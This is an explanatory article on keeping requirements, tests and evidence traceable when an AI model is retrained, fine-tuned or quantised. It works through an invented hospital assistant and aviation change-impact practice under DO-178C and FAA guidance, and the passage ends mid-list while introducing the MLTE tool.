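# Keeping requirements, tests and evidence linked when an AI model is retrained or fine-tuned

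## What links a requirement to its evidence, and what retraining does to the link

Requirements traceability is the practice of recording how each thing a system must do connects to the work that delivers it and the tests that check it. Engineers who build aircraft, cars and medical devices depend on these records because nobody can confirm that a large system is safe by reading it from end to end. They assume that any change to the system will show up somewhere in the records. Retraining an AI model breaks that assumption because it can change the model's behaviour without changing the requirements, the tests or the program code. A result that was true of the old model may then be false of the new one, with nothing in the records to show it.

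A *requirement* is a checkable statement of what the system must or must not do. A *test* is a procedure for checking it, with a set of inputs, a way of scoring the outputs and usually a pass mark. *Evidence* is a recorded result offered to support the claim that the system meets the requirement. A *trace link* is the recorded relation between the requirement, a test for it and the evidence that test produced. Trace links are often simple. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) describes the usual link between a requirement and a piece of code as a hand-typed comment above the function, containing the requirement's number. Links between requirements and tests are commonly kept in a table called a traceability matrix. NASA's *SWE-052*, the page on traceability in the agency's software engineering handbook, allows small projects to keep theirs in a spreadsheet.

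### An invented example: the hospital assistant

The following example and its numbers are invented. A hospital runs an assistant that answers patients' written questions. It uses a large language model from an outside developer, which the hospital runs on its own servers and has never trained. The assistant also includes written instructions, a tool that looks up the patient's record, and ordinary software. Clinical guidelines have changed, and the hospital is about to fine-tune the model on them, which means training it further on new examples. The assistant has five requirements, each with a result on file for the current model.

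| Requirement | Test | Evidence on file |
|---|---|---|
| R1. Dosage answers match the hospital's dosage list. | A program compares the answers to 400 dosage questions with the list. Pass mark: 98%. | 396 of 400 answers match (99%). |
| R2. Emergency symptoms trigger a referral to emergency care. | Nurses read the answers to 250 descriptions of emergencies. Pass mark: no missed referral. | 250 referrals in 250 answers. |
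| R3. No patient can reach another patient's record. Access control outside the model enforces this. | Testers send 100 forged requests straight to the access control. Pass mark: none succeeds. | 0 of 100 requests succeeded. |
| R4. The assistant gives no help with weapons. | The developer's own misuse tests on the base model, meaning the model as supplied. | The developer's system card, its published report on the model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. |
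| R5. Answers are in plain language. | A grader model scores 300 answers from 1 to 5. Pass mark: a mean of 4.0. | Mean score of 4.4. |

A *grader* is a person or system that scores the tested model's answers. The graders are a program for R1, nurses for R2, and a second language model for R5. Google Cloud's *Generative AI glossary* calls this last kind of grader an autorater.

### Why the links must work in both directions

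NASA's handbook page takes its definition of bidirectional traceability from an international vocabulary standard, which describes an association "discernible in either direction". A reviewer who traces forwards, from requirement to test, finds requirements that nobody tests. At R4, for instance, the reviewer would notice that the hospital has no test of its own. Tracing backwards, from test to requirement, reveals tests that serve no stated purpose. For example, the hospital's files might hold a set of questions in Polish with no requirement behind it. NASA calls such an item an orphan and has the team discuss whether it is necessary. If it is, they write the missing requirement.

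The backward direction matters most after a failure. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) works through a credit-approval system that scores 0.65 on a measure of equal treatment between groups, against a minimum of 0.80. The links lead from the failed score up to the planned remedy (reweighting the data by group), then to the risk of gender discrimination, the objective of non-discriminatory decisions, and finally the company's policy. Without those links, an engineer can't tell from the low score who should care about it. The forward direction matters most when someone rewrites a requirement, because the links lead to the design, code and tests that may need to change. Neither path is one-to-one. A question about a child who has swallowed too many tablets could count towards both R1 and R2, and changing it would affect both.

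Retraining changes the model, which sits between the requirement and the test result, and a conventional traceability matrix may have no column for the model. In interviews for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), developers of driving systems said that trace links need to cover models and datasets as well as code, because these also determine what the system does.

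### A link can exist and no longer be valid

Software can check whether a link exists by reading the records, for example to see whether the file connects R2 to a test and that test to a result. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026) presents VNVSPEC, a framework that maps test results back to requirements and rejects circular links, so that no requirement can derive from itself. A link is valid only if the evidence still supports the requirement, which depends on facts outside the records. A matrix with no empty cells can therefore still contain invalid links.

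Commercial tools for managing requirements record whether a link is valid separately from the link itself. IBM's *Link validity*, a manual page for one such family of tools, describes how every link is marked "suspect", "valid" or "invalid". A new link is suspect until a person reads both ends, checks whether, say, the test case validates the requirement, and marks the link valid or invalid. If anyone later edits the content of either end, the software resets the link to suspect and someone has to check it again. Changes to background data such as a priority or a modification date don't affect the status, and if the content returns to an earlier state, the link regains the status it had then.

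Now the hospital fine-tunes its model. Nobody has edited the text of R2 or any of the 250 descriptions of emergencies, so under IBM's rule the link between them stays valid. If the new guidelines alter a dose, and the tool holds the dosage list as part of R1, the edit to the list will make R1's link suspect, as it would have without any retraining. The tool is working as intended, because a link's status records whether the test suits the requirement, and R2's test still does. The weak point is now the link between the test result and the model it describes.

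*From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) uses the term "evidence continuity" for a condition on this link: the evidence must come from the configuration now in operation. Continuity breaks when a team reuses an evaluation "across a change it did not observe". The configuration includes the model version, the instructions to the model, its tools and its settings as well as the code, so identical code running a different model version counts as a different system.

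The hospital could try to repair the matrix by adding the model's file to it. IBM's tools can link files to requirements, and if all five requirements were linked to that file, the tools would mark all five as suspect whenever the model was fine-tuned. That is better than no warning, but it doesn't help the staff decide what to test first, because of how a model stores what it has learned.

### What training changes

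A language model is a neural network, a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its *weights*, and large models have billions of them. Programmers write the program, but training sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time to bring the outputs closer to what the trainers want. A *checkpoint* is one saved state of the weights, and for testing, each checkpoint is a separate model.

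*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on new data or new rewards. The hospital would start from its current checkpoint, train it on thousands of questions with answers that follow the new guidelines, and save the result as a new checkpoint. This changes weights that also help produce the model's other answers, so training on dosage questions can change its answers about referrals. Some methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on instead, but the add-on is also used for every answer.

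*Distillation* means training one model, often a smaller one, on the outputs of another. A hospital that wanted a cheaper assistant could have its current one answer 100,000 questions and train a small model to imitate the answers. Even if the small model did this very well, it would have its own weights, and every result on file would have come from testing the larger model.

*Quantisation* stores the weights at lower precision, for instance in 4 bits each instead of 16, so that the model needs less memory and costs less to run. Because 4 bits can distinguish only 16 levels, rounding changes almost every weight slightly. Quantisation often involves no training or new examples, and it is easy to mistake for a change of file format.

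A change to ordinary code is easier to trace than any of these. If the hospital also had a conventional dose calculator, and a programmer lowered a daily maximum from 4,000 milligrams to 3,000, version-control software would show the old and new lines, the programmer's name and the date. The comment above the function would give the requirement's number. Other functions may depend on this one, but they would refer to it by name, so a reviewer could find them and work out which tests to repeat.

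Comparing two checkpoints also produces a complete and exact list of differences, with millions or billions of entries. Each entry records a change in one weight, say from 0.0131 to 0.0129. None belongs specifically to R1 or R2. The same weights contribute to answers about doses and about chest pain, and no established method sorts them by requirement.

Aravantinos and Diehl point out that training changes only values in memory, not the code. They also explain why a more detailed specification does not fill the gap. Aviation's software standard expects engineers to refine requirements until a programmer can write code directly from them, but people use neural networks for functions that nobody has managed to break down in that way. They propose instead tracing requirements to the training data, the network's architecture and the training settings. This trace is useful because it records where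 the weights came from, but someone still has to test the model to learn what it now does.

### What becomes of the five results

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) observes that a dated result remains evidence about the system that was tested. The hospital's results, such as 250 referrals in 250 answers, therefore remain true of the old checkpoint after fine-tuning. If the hospital cites them for the new checkpoint, they become *carried-over evidence*, meaning results from an earlier model that support a claim about a later one without a new test. The claim may still be true, but models do shift, sometimes under an unchanged name, which is why *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) concludes that an audit result "belongs to a date". In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes returning a claim to "unresolved", rather than "refuted", once its evidence has lapsed. The scheme has not yet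 been tested empirically, but the distinction is sound, because an update leaves the hospital without grounds either to assert R2 or to deny it.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, give an exact definition of when an old record may stand. It relies on digests, short fingerprints that a program computes from a file's contents and that change when the contents change. A record is valid for a proposed release at a given time if all of the following hold:

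- an authorised party signed it;
- the rules for that check are the same as when the record was new;
- the intended use and setting are the same;
- its list of dependencies is the list that the rules declare, and each item on it has the same digest in the new release as in the record;
- the record has not passed its maximum age;
- the result was a pass.

Under this definition, R2's record fails as soon as the hospital fine-tunes the model, provided the weights are on the list of dependencies. If the list includes only the question file and the scoring script, every digest still matches, and the record passes even though it describes a model the hospital has retired. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla point out that no automatic gate can catch this omission, because the gate checks only the dependencies on the declared list.

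They also measured how often such lists are incomplete. They replayed 38,083 changes in 714 public machine-learning projects that use Data Version Control, a tool that reruns a step only when something on the step's declared list has changed. Trusting the lists avoided 83.4% of the runs, but in 3.3% of the changes it kept an old result even though the code or settings behind that result had changed. This problem could affect 31% of the projects, and steps that evaluate models were the most exposed. The two researchers checked 40 such cases by hand and confirmed a real undeclared dependency in 36. The study is good evidence that incomplete lists are common, but the 31% figure does not estimate how often teams forget to list the weights. The omissions it counted were code and configuration files, and the public repositories may not resemble a hospital's or a company's.

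The effect of fine-tuning on each of the hospital's links therefore depends on how the result behind it was produced. The results for R1 and R2 come directly from the model's answers, so both lapse. Staff will probably remember to retest R1, because the new guidelines are about dosage, but R2 is easier to forget. The tests themselves mostly remain usable. Reynolds (2026) notes in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that task definitions, reference answers and scoring procedures can often be reused for a new model, but claims about a model's outputs need new evidence once the model has changed materially.

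R3 looks the safest because its test exercised the access control directly, without a model. The hospital still has to show that the access control is really separate from the model. In Srivastava's invented example of a customer-service agent that issues refunds, a check on the server blocks large refunds whatever the model produces. He still lists the model as a critical dependency of the evidence for that check, and a major model update invalidates that evidence. If real patient letters got into the hospital's fine-tuning data, the model could also repeat them without calling the record system, so the access control would not block them.

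R4 depends on tests run by another organisation, the model's developer. The developer knows which model it tested and can specify which changes void its results, but it has never seen the hospital's fine-tuned version. Once the model is updated, R4 has only carried-over evidence. A hospital that rented its model over the internet might be unable to link the model even to that evidence. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of what providers disclose after release, credits a provider with traceability only if an outsider can connect the model on offer to a specific published safety evaluation.

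R5 depends on two models, the assistant and its grader. Fine-tuning changes the assistant, and a new version of the grader could change the scores of identical answers. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues more generally that a change in the service (its weights, instructions, search or filters) and a change in the standard for judging its answers can each invalidate a different part of an assessment. If the assistant and the grader both change in the same month, a fall from 4.4 to 4.1 has no clear cause.

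### The questions an update raises

Before the fine-tuned assistant reaches patients, the hospital's staff, and anyone who has to judge their work, need answers to these questions, roughly in this order:

1. What does established practice for safety-critical software ask for after a change, and how much of it still works when the change is in the weights?
2. Which checkpoint produced each result on file, and with which version of the questions, the settings and the grader?
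3. Which of the five requirements does the new training put in doubt? Engineers call this change impact analysis: working out, before they accept a change, what it affects and what they must check again.
4. What did the old model get right that the new one gets wrong? Finding out is the job of regression testing, which means repeating tests after a change.
5. When can an earlier result stand in for a new test, and how have AI companies defended that choice?
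6. Which retests do laws, standards and companies' own policies fix in advance, whatever the staff think of this particular update?
7. Which parts of the safety argument need rewriting, and who decides on release?
8. How good is the evidence that any of these methods catches what an update breaks?

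## How certified software handles a change, and where the method fails for trained models

Makers of aircraft software have long had to show that a change to an approved program leaves the aircraft safe. They usually follow DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issues as ED-12C. In its 2017 circular AC 20-115D, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts the standard as one way, but not the only way, to meet its rules.

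Under DO-178C, engineers write high-level requirements for the software and refine them into low-level requirements precise enough to program from. They keep trace links in both directions between the requirements, the source code and the tests. How much of this a program needs depends on its level, which ranges from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety.

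### The analysis, step by step

Two FAA documents describe change impact analysis in some detail. The fuller account is chapter 11 of *Software Approval Guidelines* (Order 8110.49, 2003), which the FAA wrote for DO-178B, the previous edition of the standard, and has since withdrawn. *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (AC 00-69, 2017) is a short circular that the FAA labels as best practice rather than guidance.

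A hypothetical fuel gauge shows how the steps fit together. The gauge flickers in turbulence, so its manufacturer proposes to average the sensor's readings over four seconds instead of one.

1. Fix the baseline. The engineers name the released version on which they will build the new one. They add a summary of the changes, the problem reports that the changes will fix, and any new functions. The gauge has one problem report, from pilots, and no new functions.
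2. List the changed items. AC 00-69 names eight kinds: the software's level; the development or test environment; the processes; the tools; the processor and other hardware; the configuration data; the software's interfaces, inputs and outputs; and its requirements, design, architecture and code. If the manufacturer has also upgraded its compiler, that goes on the list, because a new compiler can turn the same source code into different machine code.
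3. Follow the trace links. The engineers look for items that the change affects as well as those it alters. The new averaging serves a requirement for a steady display. However, the low-fuel warning reads the same averaged value, and another requirement says that the warning must appear within two seconds.
4. Mark the suspect links. This term comes from requirements tools, and the FAA's instructions for the analysis don't use it. If the manufacturer's records link the warning requirement to the averaging code, the tool marks that link when someone edits the code. If nobody recorded the link, an engineer has to notice the dependency.
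5. Classify the change as major or minor, according to whether it could harm the safe operation of the aircraft.
6. Choose the tests to repeat. The engineers name the existing tests to run again and write new ones where the old ones fall short. They also check for harm elsewhere with regression tests, which can range from tests of a single module to test flights. For the gauge, they would repeat the display and warning tests.
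7. Record the result. A summary goes into the plan that the manufacturer submits for certification or into the closing report, called the Software Accomplishment Summary. A configuration index lists which documents are new, modified or reused.

Classifying the change takes the most judgement. Chapter 11 of the FAA's 2003 order lists ten kinds of analysis to support it, and adds that a particular product may need others.

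| Analysis | What the engineers check |
|---|---|
| Traceability | Which requirements, design elements, code and tests the change could affect |
| Memory margin | Whether enough spare memory remains |
| Timing margin | Whether tasks still finish on time, with room to spare |
| Data flow | Whether changes in the data that components exchange do any harm |
| Control flow | Whether changes in how components call each other do any harm |
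| Input and output | Whether traffic with hardware and data buses stays within its limits |
| Development environment and process | Whether new compilers, settings or tools harm the product |
| Operational characteristics | Whether changes to filters, limits or error handling do any harm |
| Certification maintenance requirements | Whether the aircraft needs new or different mandatory maintenance |
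| Partitioning | Whether the barriers that protect components from each other still hold |

The order also lists signs of possible harm. Three have numbers: less than 5% of memory remains spare, the timing margin falls below 10%, or engineers must redo more than half of the analysis of how components interact. Others, such as a heavier workload for pilots or a change in warnings, do not. The gauge's delayed low-fuel warning is a change in warnings, although the manufacturer meant only to steady a display.

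How closely the regulator reviews a change depends on whether it is classified as minor or major. Once the manufacturer has verified and documented a minor change, it can proceed without further oversight. For a major change, the FAA or an engineer it has authorised reviews the manufacturer's plan for handling it. The manufacturer proposes the classification, but the FAA has to agree, either case by case or by approving the manufacturer's classification procedure in advance. Until someone with that authority agrees that a change is minor, the equipment should not go into an aircraft that flies.

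### What became of chapter 11

In March 2018 the FAA replaced the order with a shorter one, *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), or Order 8110.49A. The new order omits chapters 5 to 16 "to eliminate duplication or conflict". The FAA explains that the topics in those chapters are now covered by AC 20-115D and AC 00-69 or "were removed", but doesn't specify what happened to each one.

AC 20-115D covers impact analysis in a paragraph on modifying software that the FAA approved under earlier editions of the DO-178 standard. The FAA tells manufacturers to identify the changes, carry out the relevant analyses from section 12.1 of DO-178C, do any verification those analyses require, and summarise the results. AC 00-69, which the FAA lists as active, sets out the baseline for the analysis and eight kinds of changed item.

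The passages on impact analysis in the two circulars do not repeat the percentages or the procedure for classifying a change. Chapter 11 took the distinction between major and minor changes from federal aviation regulations, so that distinction did not depend on the chapter. A manufacturer can still use the ten analyses as a checklist, but an auditor should not accept a reference to chapter 11 as proof of compliance with current FAA policy.

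### Choosing tests from code dependencies

The simplest way to test a program after a change is to rerun every test. For a large program this can take too long, so engineers use regression test selection, which picks only the tests that the change could affect. *When Automated Program Repair Meets Regression Testing* (2021) explains that a test unaffected by the changed code would give the same result on the old and new versions.

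Jones (2016), in *Addressing the Regression Test Problem with Change Impact Analysis for Ada*, describes a method for Ada, a programming language used in safety-critical systems. It needs three sets of facts about the program:

- which functions each package (a unit of Ada code) contains;
- which other packages each package refers to;
- which functions each test executed when it last ran.

A tool reads the first two from the source code and collects the third by running the tests. After a change, it starts from the changed item, adds everything that depends on it, then everything that depends on those additions, and continues until it finds nothing new. If *Covers(t)* is the set of functions that test *t* executed, and *Affected(c)* is the set of functions that change *c* could affect, the tool then selects every test *t* for which *Covers(t)* and *Affected(c)* overlap.

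In Jones's example, package A contains a function, Foo, which adds a number to the result of Bar, a function in package B. A test of Foo therefore also executes Bar. If a programmer edits the body of package B, the tool marks Bar as affected, finds that the test of Foo executed it, and selects that test even though nobody edited package A.

The two sources of information compensate for each other's weaknesses. Analysis of the source code alone allows for every possible path through the program, so it may select almost every test. Records of past runs are more precise, but they miss any path that no run has taken. Jones reports that using both cut test runs by 97% on IRONSIDES, an internet name server written in Ada. However, he worked for the company that sells the tool, and a result from one program doesn't show what saving is typical.

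A selection method is *safe* if it selects every test that the changed code might affect. A safe method can leave out a test that executes nothing the change could affect, because the test's old result still holds. This reasoning fails if the list of dependencies is incomplete, which is the weakness that Mukhopadhyay and Nalla measured in machine-learning projects, or if the same test can give different results on the same program. Some newer tools use machine learning to predict which tests will fail. *Efficient Incremental Code Coverage Analysis for Regression Test Suites* (2024) points out that these tools are inherently unsafe because a prediction can miss an affected test.

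### How engineers do it in industry

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, requires much the same analysis. *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk, 2016) quotes the clause, which says the analysis must determine which software modules a modification affects and which earlier safety activities the team must repeat. The second requirement covers more than choosing which tests to run. For instance, a team might have to repeat its hazard analysis, which could show that the change has created a danger for which no test exists.

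Borg and his colleagues interviewed 14 engineers, six in Sweden and eight in India, at a company that makes industrial control systems. The product dates from the 1980s and has more than a million lines of code. Before committing a change, developers fill in a form with 12 questions, such as which code files the change modifies, which documents need updating, which test cases to run, and which requirements the test organisation must check again. The completed forms become part of the safety case that an outside assessor reviews.

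The researchers estimate that a developer does about one analysis a week, at one or two hours each, which adds up to 50 to 100 hours a year. That total may be too low, because seven of the engineers put the average at four hours or more per analysis. The study is also preliminary, and one person carried out and analysed all the interviews.

The engineers had trouble working out which requirements, documents and tests a change affected, especially tests it affected only indirectly. None of them named the effect on source code as a major challenge. Some struggled to see the point of the form, and one said, "I'm not sure whether my answers are true or not".

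A larger survey suggests that the company is not unusual. *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (De la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2016) collected 97 valid responses from 28 countries and 16 industries. Among those who answered for each type of item, 32% analysed the impact of source-code changes entirely by hand, compared with 40% for changes to requirements and 68% for changes to assumptions about how and where the system would operate. Half of those who answered a question about challenges said that tool support was insufficient in most or all of their projects. Even for ordinary software, then, the automated selection that Jones describes covers the part of the job that engineers find easiest.

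### Why the weights break the chain

In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) examined which DO-178C objectives a neural network could meet. They concluded that a network cannot meet the traceability objectives, because nobody can map the values of its weights to the particular functions it performs.

The standard's measures of test coverage don't help either. Under DO-178C, engineers must check which parts of the code their tests have executed, since code that no test reaches may do something unintended. But a typical neural network performs the same arithmetic whatever the input. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a single random input can execute 100% of the code, so engineers can easily reach full coverage and learn almost nothing about the network's behaviour.

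This also prevents test selection from working. Suppose the hospital from the previous section applied Jones's method to its fine-tuned assistant. If its tool tracked only code, it would find no change and select no tests. If the tool treated the weights file as a single item, it would select every test that uses the model. This is safe, but it is the "retest all" approach that the method was meant to avoid. The tool can't select only the relevant tests, because nobody can sort the weights by requirement.

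Several of the FAA's ten analyses would also reveal no problem. Retraining a network without changing its architecture doesn't change its memory use or the number of calculations per pass, so the margins would look acceptable even if the network performed much worse. The analysis of operational characteristics comes closest to addressing this, but it was written for changes to things like filters and limits, and an engineer can usually work out the effects of those.

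AC 00-69 lists eight kinds of changed item, but doesn't name training data or weights. Dmitriev and colleagues considered and rejected treating a file of weights as configuration data, DO-178C's category for files that alter a program's behaviour without altering its executable code. They rejected it because the standard requires engineers to verify all the behaviour that results from the contents of such a file. Engineers can do that for a small configuration table, but not for a large network.

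### A route for low-criticality software

Dmitriev and colleagues propose a way around the problem for software at Level D, one step above the level with no effect on safety. It works as follows:

1. Engineers write ordinary textual requirements for what the network must do. These serve as both the system's requirements and the software's high-level requirements.
2. They train the network before software development begins and then freeze its weights.
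3. They treat the frozen network as the low-level requirements. This is less odd than it sounds, because a network is a precise description of a calculation and a programmer can write code directly from it.
4. They test the finished program against the textual requirements, with both normal and abnormal inputs.

At Level D, DO-178C's objectives for low-level requirements don't apply, so nobody has to trace the weights to anything. On this reading, a network can meet every applicable objective of DO-178C and three related standards.

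The argument is careful but narrow. It rests on the text of the standards, and the three researchers did not take a real system through certification. It identifies the level at which the standard no longer requires weights to be traceable, but it does not make them traceable, so the problem remains at Levels A to C. EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE had begun work on a dedicated industry standard for machine learning, which the researchers expected to take perhaps many years.

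Their proposal also excludes networks that keep learning in service. But a network that engineers retrain on the ground and reload would, under the proposal, amount to a new set of low-level requirements, and so to a software change that needs an impact analysis. Because the tests are linked only to the high-level requirements, the engineers would have no grounds for skipping any test of the network's own behaviour.

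The hospital's records already look much like this. R1 and R2 are textual requirements, and staff test them by checking the assistant's answers, without tracing anything inside the model. But aviation accepts the Level D route because a failure of the software would have only minor effects. A missed emergency referral could kill a patient, so the hospital can structure its argument the same way but can't assume that this kind of testing is enough.

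### Tracing the training instead of the weights

Aravantinos and Diehl propose linking requirements to the training data, architecture and training settings. They also propose two kinds of record that could help with an update.

One of these is a *domain coverage model*, which divides a broad requirement into situations. Their example is a requirement to recognise obstacles in an urban setting. If all the training images show cities, every image traces to the whole requirement, and the links don't show why any particular image was included. Dividing "urban" into one-way streets, roundabouts and so on gives each image a more specific reason for inclusion and reveals situations that have no images. The division is too coarse if too many images trace to one situation, and too fine if hardly any do.

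The hospital could divide its new training examples in the same way, by drug and age group. It might then see, before training, that the examples include many adult doses and hardly any for children. But an anonymous reviewer whose comments Aravantinos and Diehl reprint objected that such links give no confidence that a trained network meets its high-level requirements. Another reviewer complained that the paper described each idea in only about half a page. The safety conference SAFECOMP rejected the paper in 2019.

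Aravantinos and Diehl also propose tracing each version of a network to the one before it. Developers arrive at a network by trial and error, so the best justification they can offer for a version is often that it scored better than the previous one. Under the proposal, they would record the previous version, its score and the reason for the change, so that a reviewer can check each claimed improvement. Aravantinos and Diehl admit that a developer could cheat by hiding the failed attempts and presenting the last one as the first.

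Two other limits of the proposal matter more for retraining. It assumes a fixed dataset, but the hospital is retraining because it has new data. It also relies on a single measure of quality. If the hospital combined its results into one score, better dosage answers could outweigh a few missed referrals, and the record would show an improvement. Scoring each requirement separately would avoid this.

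### What still works after retraining

Baselines carry over almost unchanged to trained models. Dmitriev and colleagues found that the standard's objectives for identifying, controlling and archiving versions don't depend on the technology, and that a machine-learning system can meet them at any level, though large datasets may need extra care. The hospital can name the old checkpoint as its baseline and the new one as the changed item if it has recorded enough to identify both.

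The practice of recording the reasons for a change also carries over, and it matters more for trained models. Comparing two checkpoints doesn't reveal why the hospital retrained the model or what it expected to improve, so someone has to record this at the time. The FAA's practice of agreeing on a classification procedure in advance is worth keeping too, and makers of medical devices can already agree on change plans with their regulators in a similar way. The memory and timing thresholds are of little use for classifying a change in weights, so the procedure would need criteria based on the model's behaviour.

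Suspect links still work as warnings, although, as the previous section explained, they don't help the hospital decide what to test first.

The older method is also still useful for the software around the model. When a major change affects a component but does not alter it, engineers may be able to skip a new analysis of which lines of code the tests execute, under another chapter of the FAA's withdrawn order. They still have to test the component's requirements and its connections with other components. The hospital's tool for looking up patient records is one such component. Its code is the same, but a fine-tuned model might send it requests in a different form, which staff can test for directly.

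Selecting tests from code dependencies does not work for the model itself, and no other method has the same guarantee. Some researchers instead select individual test inputs, such as those for which the network's predictions are least certain. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) warns that the methods that rank best on image networks may not rank best on language models that classify code.

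Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, argue that after retraining, safety becomes something to measure by how many real regressions a selection rule lets through. They tried several rules on a simulated two-armed robot that fits a peg into a hole using a sequence of separately trained modules. In each of 48 updates, they replaced one module and used each rule to judge whether the whole sequence had got worse.

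A rule based only on how well each module performed by itself agreed with the reference verdict in 36 cases (75%). Retesting the full sequence every time did no better. One likely reason is that the rules allowed a drop of up to five percentage points, while the reference verdict allowed none. The best rule retested the full sequence only when the modules' own scores were close. It agreed in 39 cases (81%), with half the testing effort of retesting everything. Measuring how differently the modules behaved did not identify the module that mattered most.

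The result is encouraging, but the best rule led by only three decisions on one simulated task, and the robot's modules have separate functions, unlike the weights of a language model. Qin and colleagues could count a rule's mistakes only because they had tested the full sequence after every update. The hospital is about to fine-tune its model for the first time, so it has no such history. It can't know how often a shortcut would have missed a failure until it has retested everything after several updates.

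## Recording which model was tested and with which version of the test

Even a full retest is of little use at the next update unless the hospital knows exactly which model and which test produced each score. The names of the model and the test are not enough to identify them. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, a language model with published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same benchmark. The difference came from the evaluation harness, the software that puts the questions to the model and scores its answers.

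Published results often lack the details that would explain such a gap. Batzner and colleagues collected results for 22,235 models in 31 reporting formats. On average across the formats, only 27% of results included the platform that ran the model, and 23% included the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each word.

### What the record must contain

*Best Practice* (2026) is a guide for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that they keep full logs of the tested model's answers and the grader's judgements, and record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all settings. Such advice is recent. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, invited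 comments on a similar draft until March 2026 and described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

Someone who maintains requirements through a model update also needs to know how the requirement is worded and which earlier models the current one was derived from. The table shows an invented record for R1, the hospital's requirement on dosage answers, next to the record staff have started for the fine-tuned model.

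| Field | Current model | Fine-tuned model, not yet tested |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | R1, wording 2: "Dosage answers match the hospital's dosage list." | Same |
| Weights | Digest 7c1e…, 16-bit | Digest b904…, 16-bit |
| Parent model | None (weights as supplied by the developer) | 7c1e… |
| Training data | Developer's own, version unknown | Guideline examples, version 1.3 |
| System prompt (the standing instructions) | Version 8 | Same |
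| Sampling settings and reasoning effort | Temperature 0, low effort | Same |
| Serving software | Version 4.2 | Same |
| Tools | Record lookup 3.0, with fictional patients | Same |
| External safeguards | Output filter off | Same |
| Test items | 400 questions, version 5 | Same |
| Reference answers | Dosage list, March edition | Dosage list, November edition |
| Grader | Matching program, version 2.4 | Same |
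| Repeats | 3 answers per question | Same |
| Pass rule | A question counts if all 3 answers match. At least 98% must count. | Same |
| Result and date | 396 of 400, pass, 14 September | None |

The comparison shows that the update changes the test as well as the model, because new guidelines mean new correct answers.

The digest of the weights identifies the checkpoint, but the same weights can behave differently in different serving software. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the results with published ones. On one benchmark, the published answers from the model Pythia were empty and scored zero, but in the rerun it produced text that scored slightly above zero. The hospital is particularly exposed to such faults because it runs its own model.

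*Reasoning effort* is a setting for how much work a model does before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to two models, reports safety tests run at the lowest effort the company deploys and capability tests run at the highest. Two scores in the document can therefore come from the same weights at very different effort settings. OpenAI also ran its tests for disallowed content without the safeguards that surround the model in its products. A record has to state which safeguards were on, because a result measured with a filter no longer applies once someone replaces the filter.

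The number of repeats matters because a model can answer the same question differently even at temperature zero, for example when a provider processes several requests together. Suppose each answer has a 90% chance of matching the dosage list, independently of the others. Under the hospital's rule, which requires all three answers to match, the question counts as passed 73% of the time. If two matches were enough, it would pass 97% of the time, and if one were enough, 99.9%. A change to this rule could therefore be mistaken for a change in the model.

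Nobody should edit a record after it is made. In the Every Eval Ever database, contributors handle errors by adding a correction or retraction and leaving the original in place.

### How much of the model's history to track

Staff can run R1's test without knowing the model's parent or training data, and specialists disagree about whether a certification record needs this information. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) argue in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* that two items are enough. The first is the model itself, including its architecture, weights and hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training). The second is the *certification dataset*, the test data on which the model must perform well enough.

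Durand and Dubois worked for Xwing, a company developing autonomous aircraft, and their example is a network that finds the runway in camera images. They compare certifying the network to certifying hardware, because both are judged by how the finished item performs. Many different models could come from the same training data, so you can't tell from the data whether a particular model works. They encourage developers to keep the training data, starting weights, random seeds and logs. Their own team versions its data and takes a snapshot of the code, software and hardware for every training run. They regard these steps as good internal practice that "might not be as critical" for certification.

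Some developers of driving systems want links that go further back. In the interviews for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, seven of the 19 participants raised traceability. One wanted to show the public exactly which data had trained a model. Another wanted links to scenarios, which describe particular driving situations, so that an engineer tracing back to a safety goal could see which situation it concerned. The car industry's process standard, Automotive SPICE 4.0, requires some of these links. The extract in Eclipse S-CORE's *MLE.4 Machine Learning Model Testing* requires two-way links between the test data and the requirements for that data, though it covers testing rather than training. The interviews don't show whether longer links catch more faults.

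Durand and colleagues' short list is enough to establish that a particular model passes a particular test, but not that the test was fair. They require the developer to confirm that no certification image was used in building the model, which nobody can do without a record of the training data. They also assume that the model always gives the same output for the same input and that the conditions in which it will operate can be listed completely, but the hospital can't list everything that patients might ask.

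The longer record is also useful after an update, because the contents of the new training data will be one of the few clues staff have about which requirements the fine-tuning has put in doubt. The hospital creates that data itself, so it can easily record the version. The accurate entry for the developer's original training data is "unknown".

### Tools that tie results to requirements

*MLTEing Models* (Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2023) points out that popular tools for logging machine-learning experiments record a model's scores but not the system's requirements. It proposes Machine Learning Test and Evaluation (MLTE), an open-source process and set of Python tools from the US Army and Carnegie Mellon University.

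A team using MLTE works through these steps:

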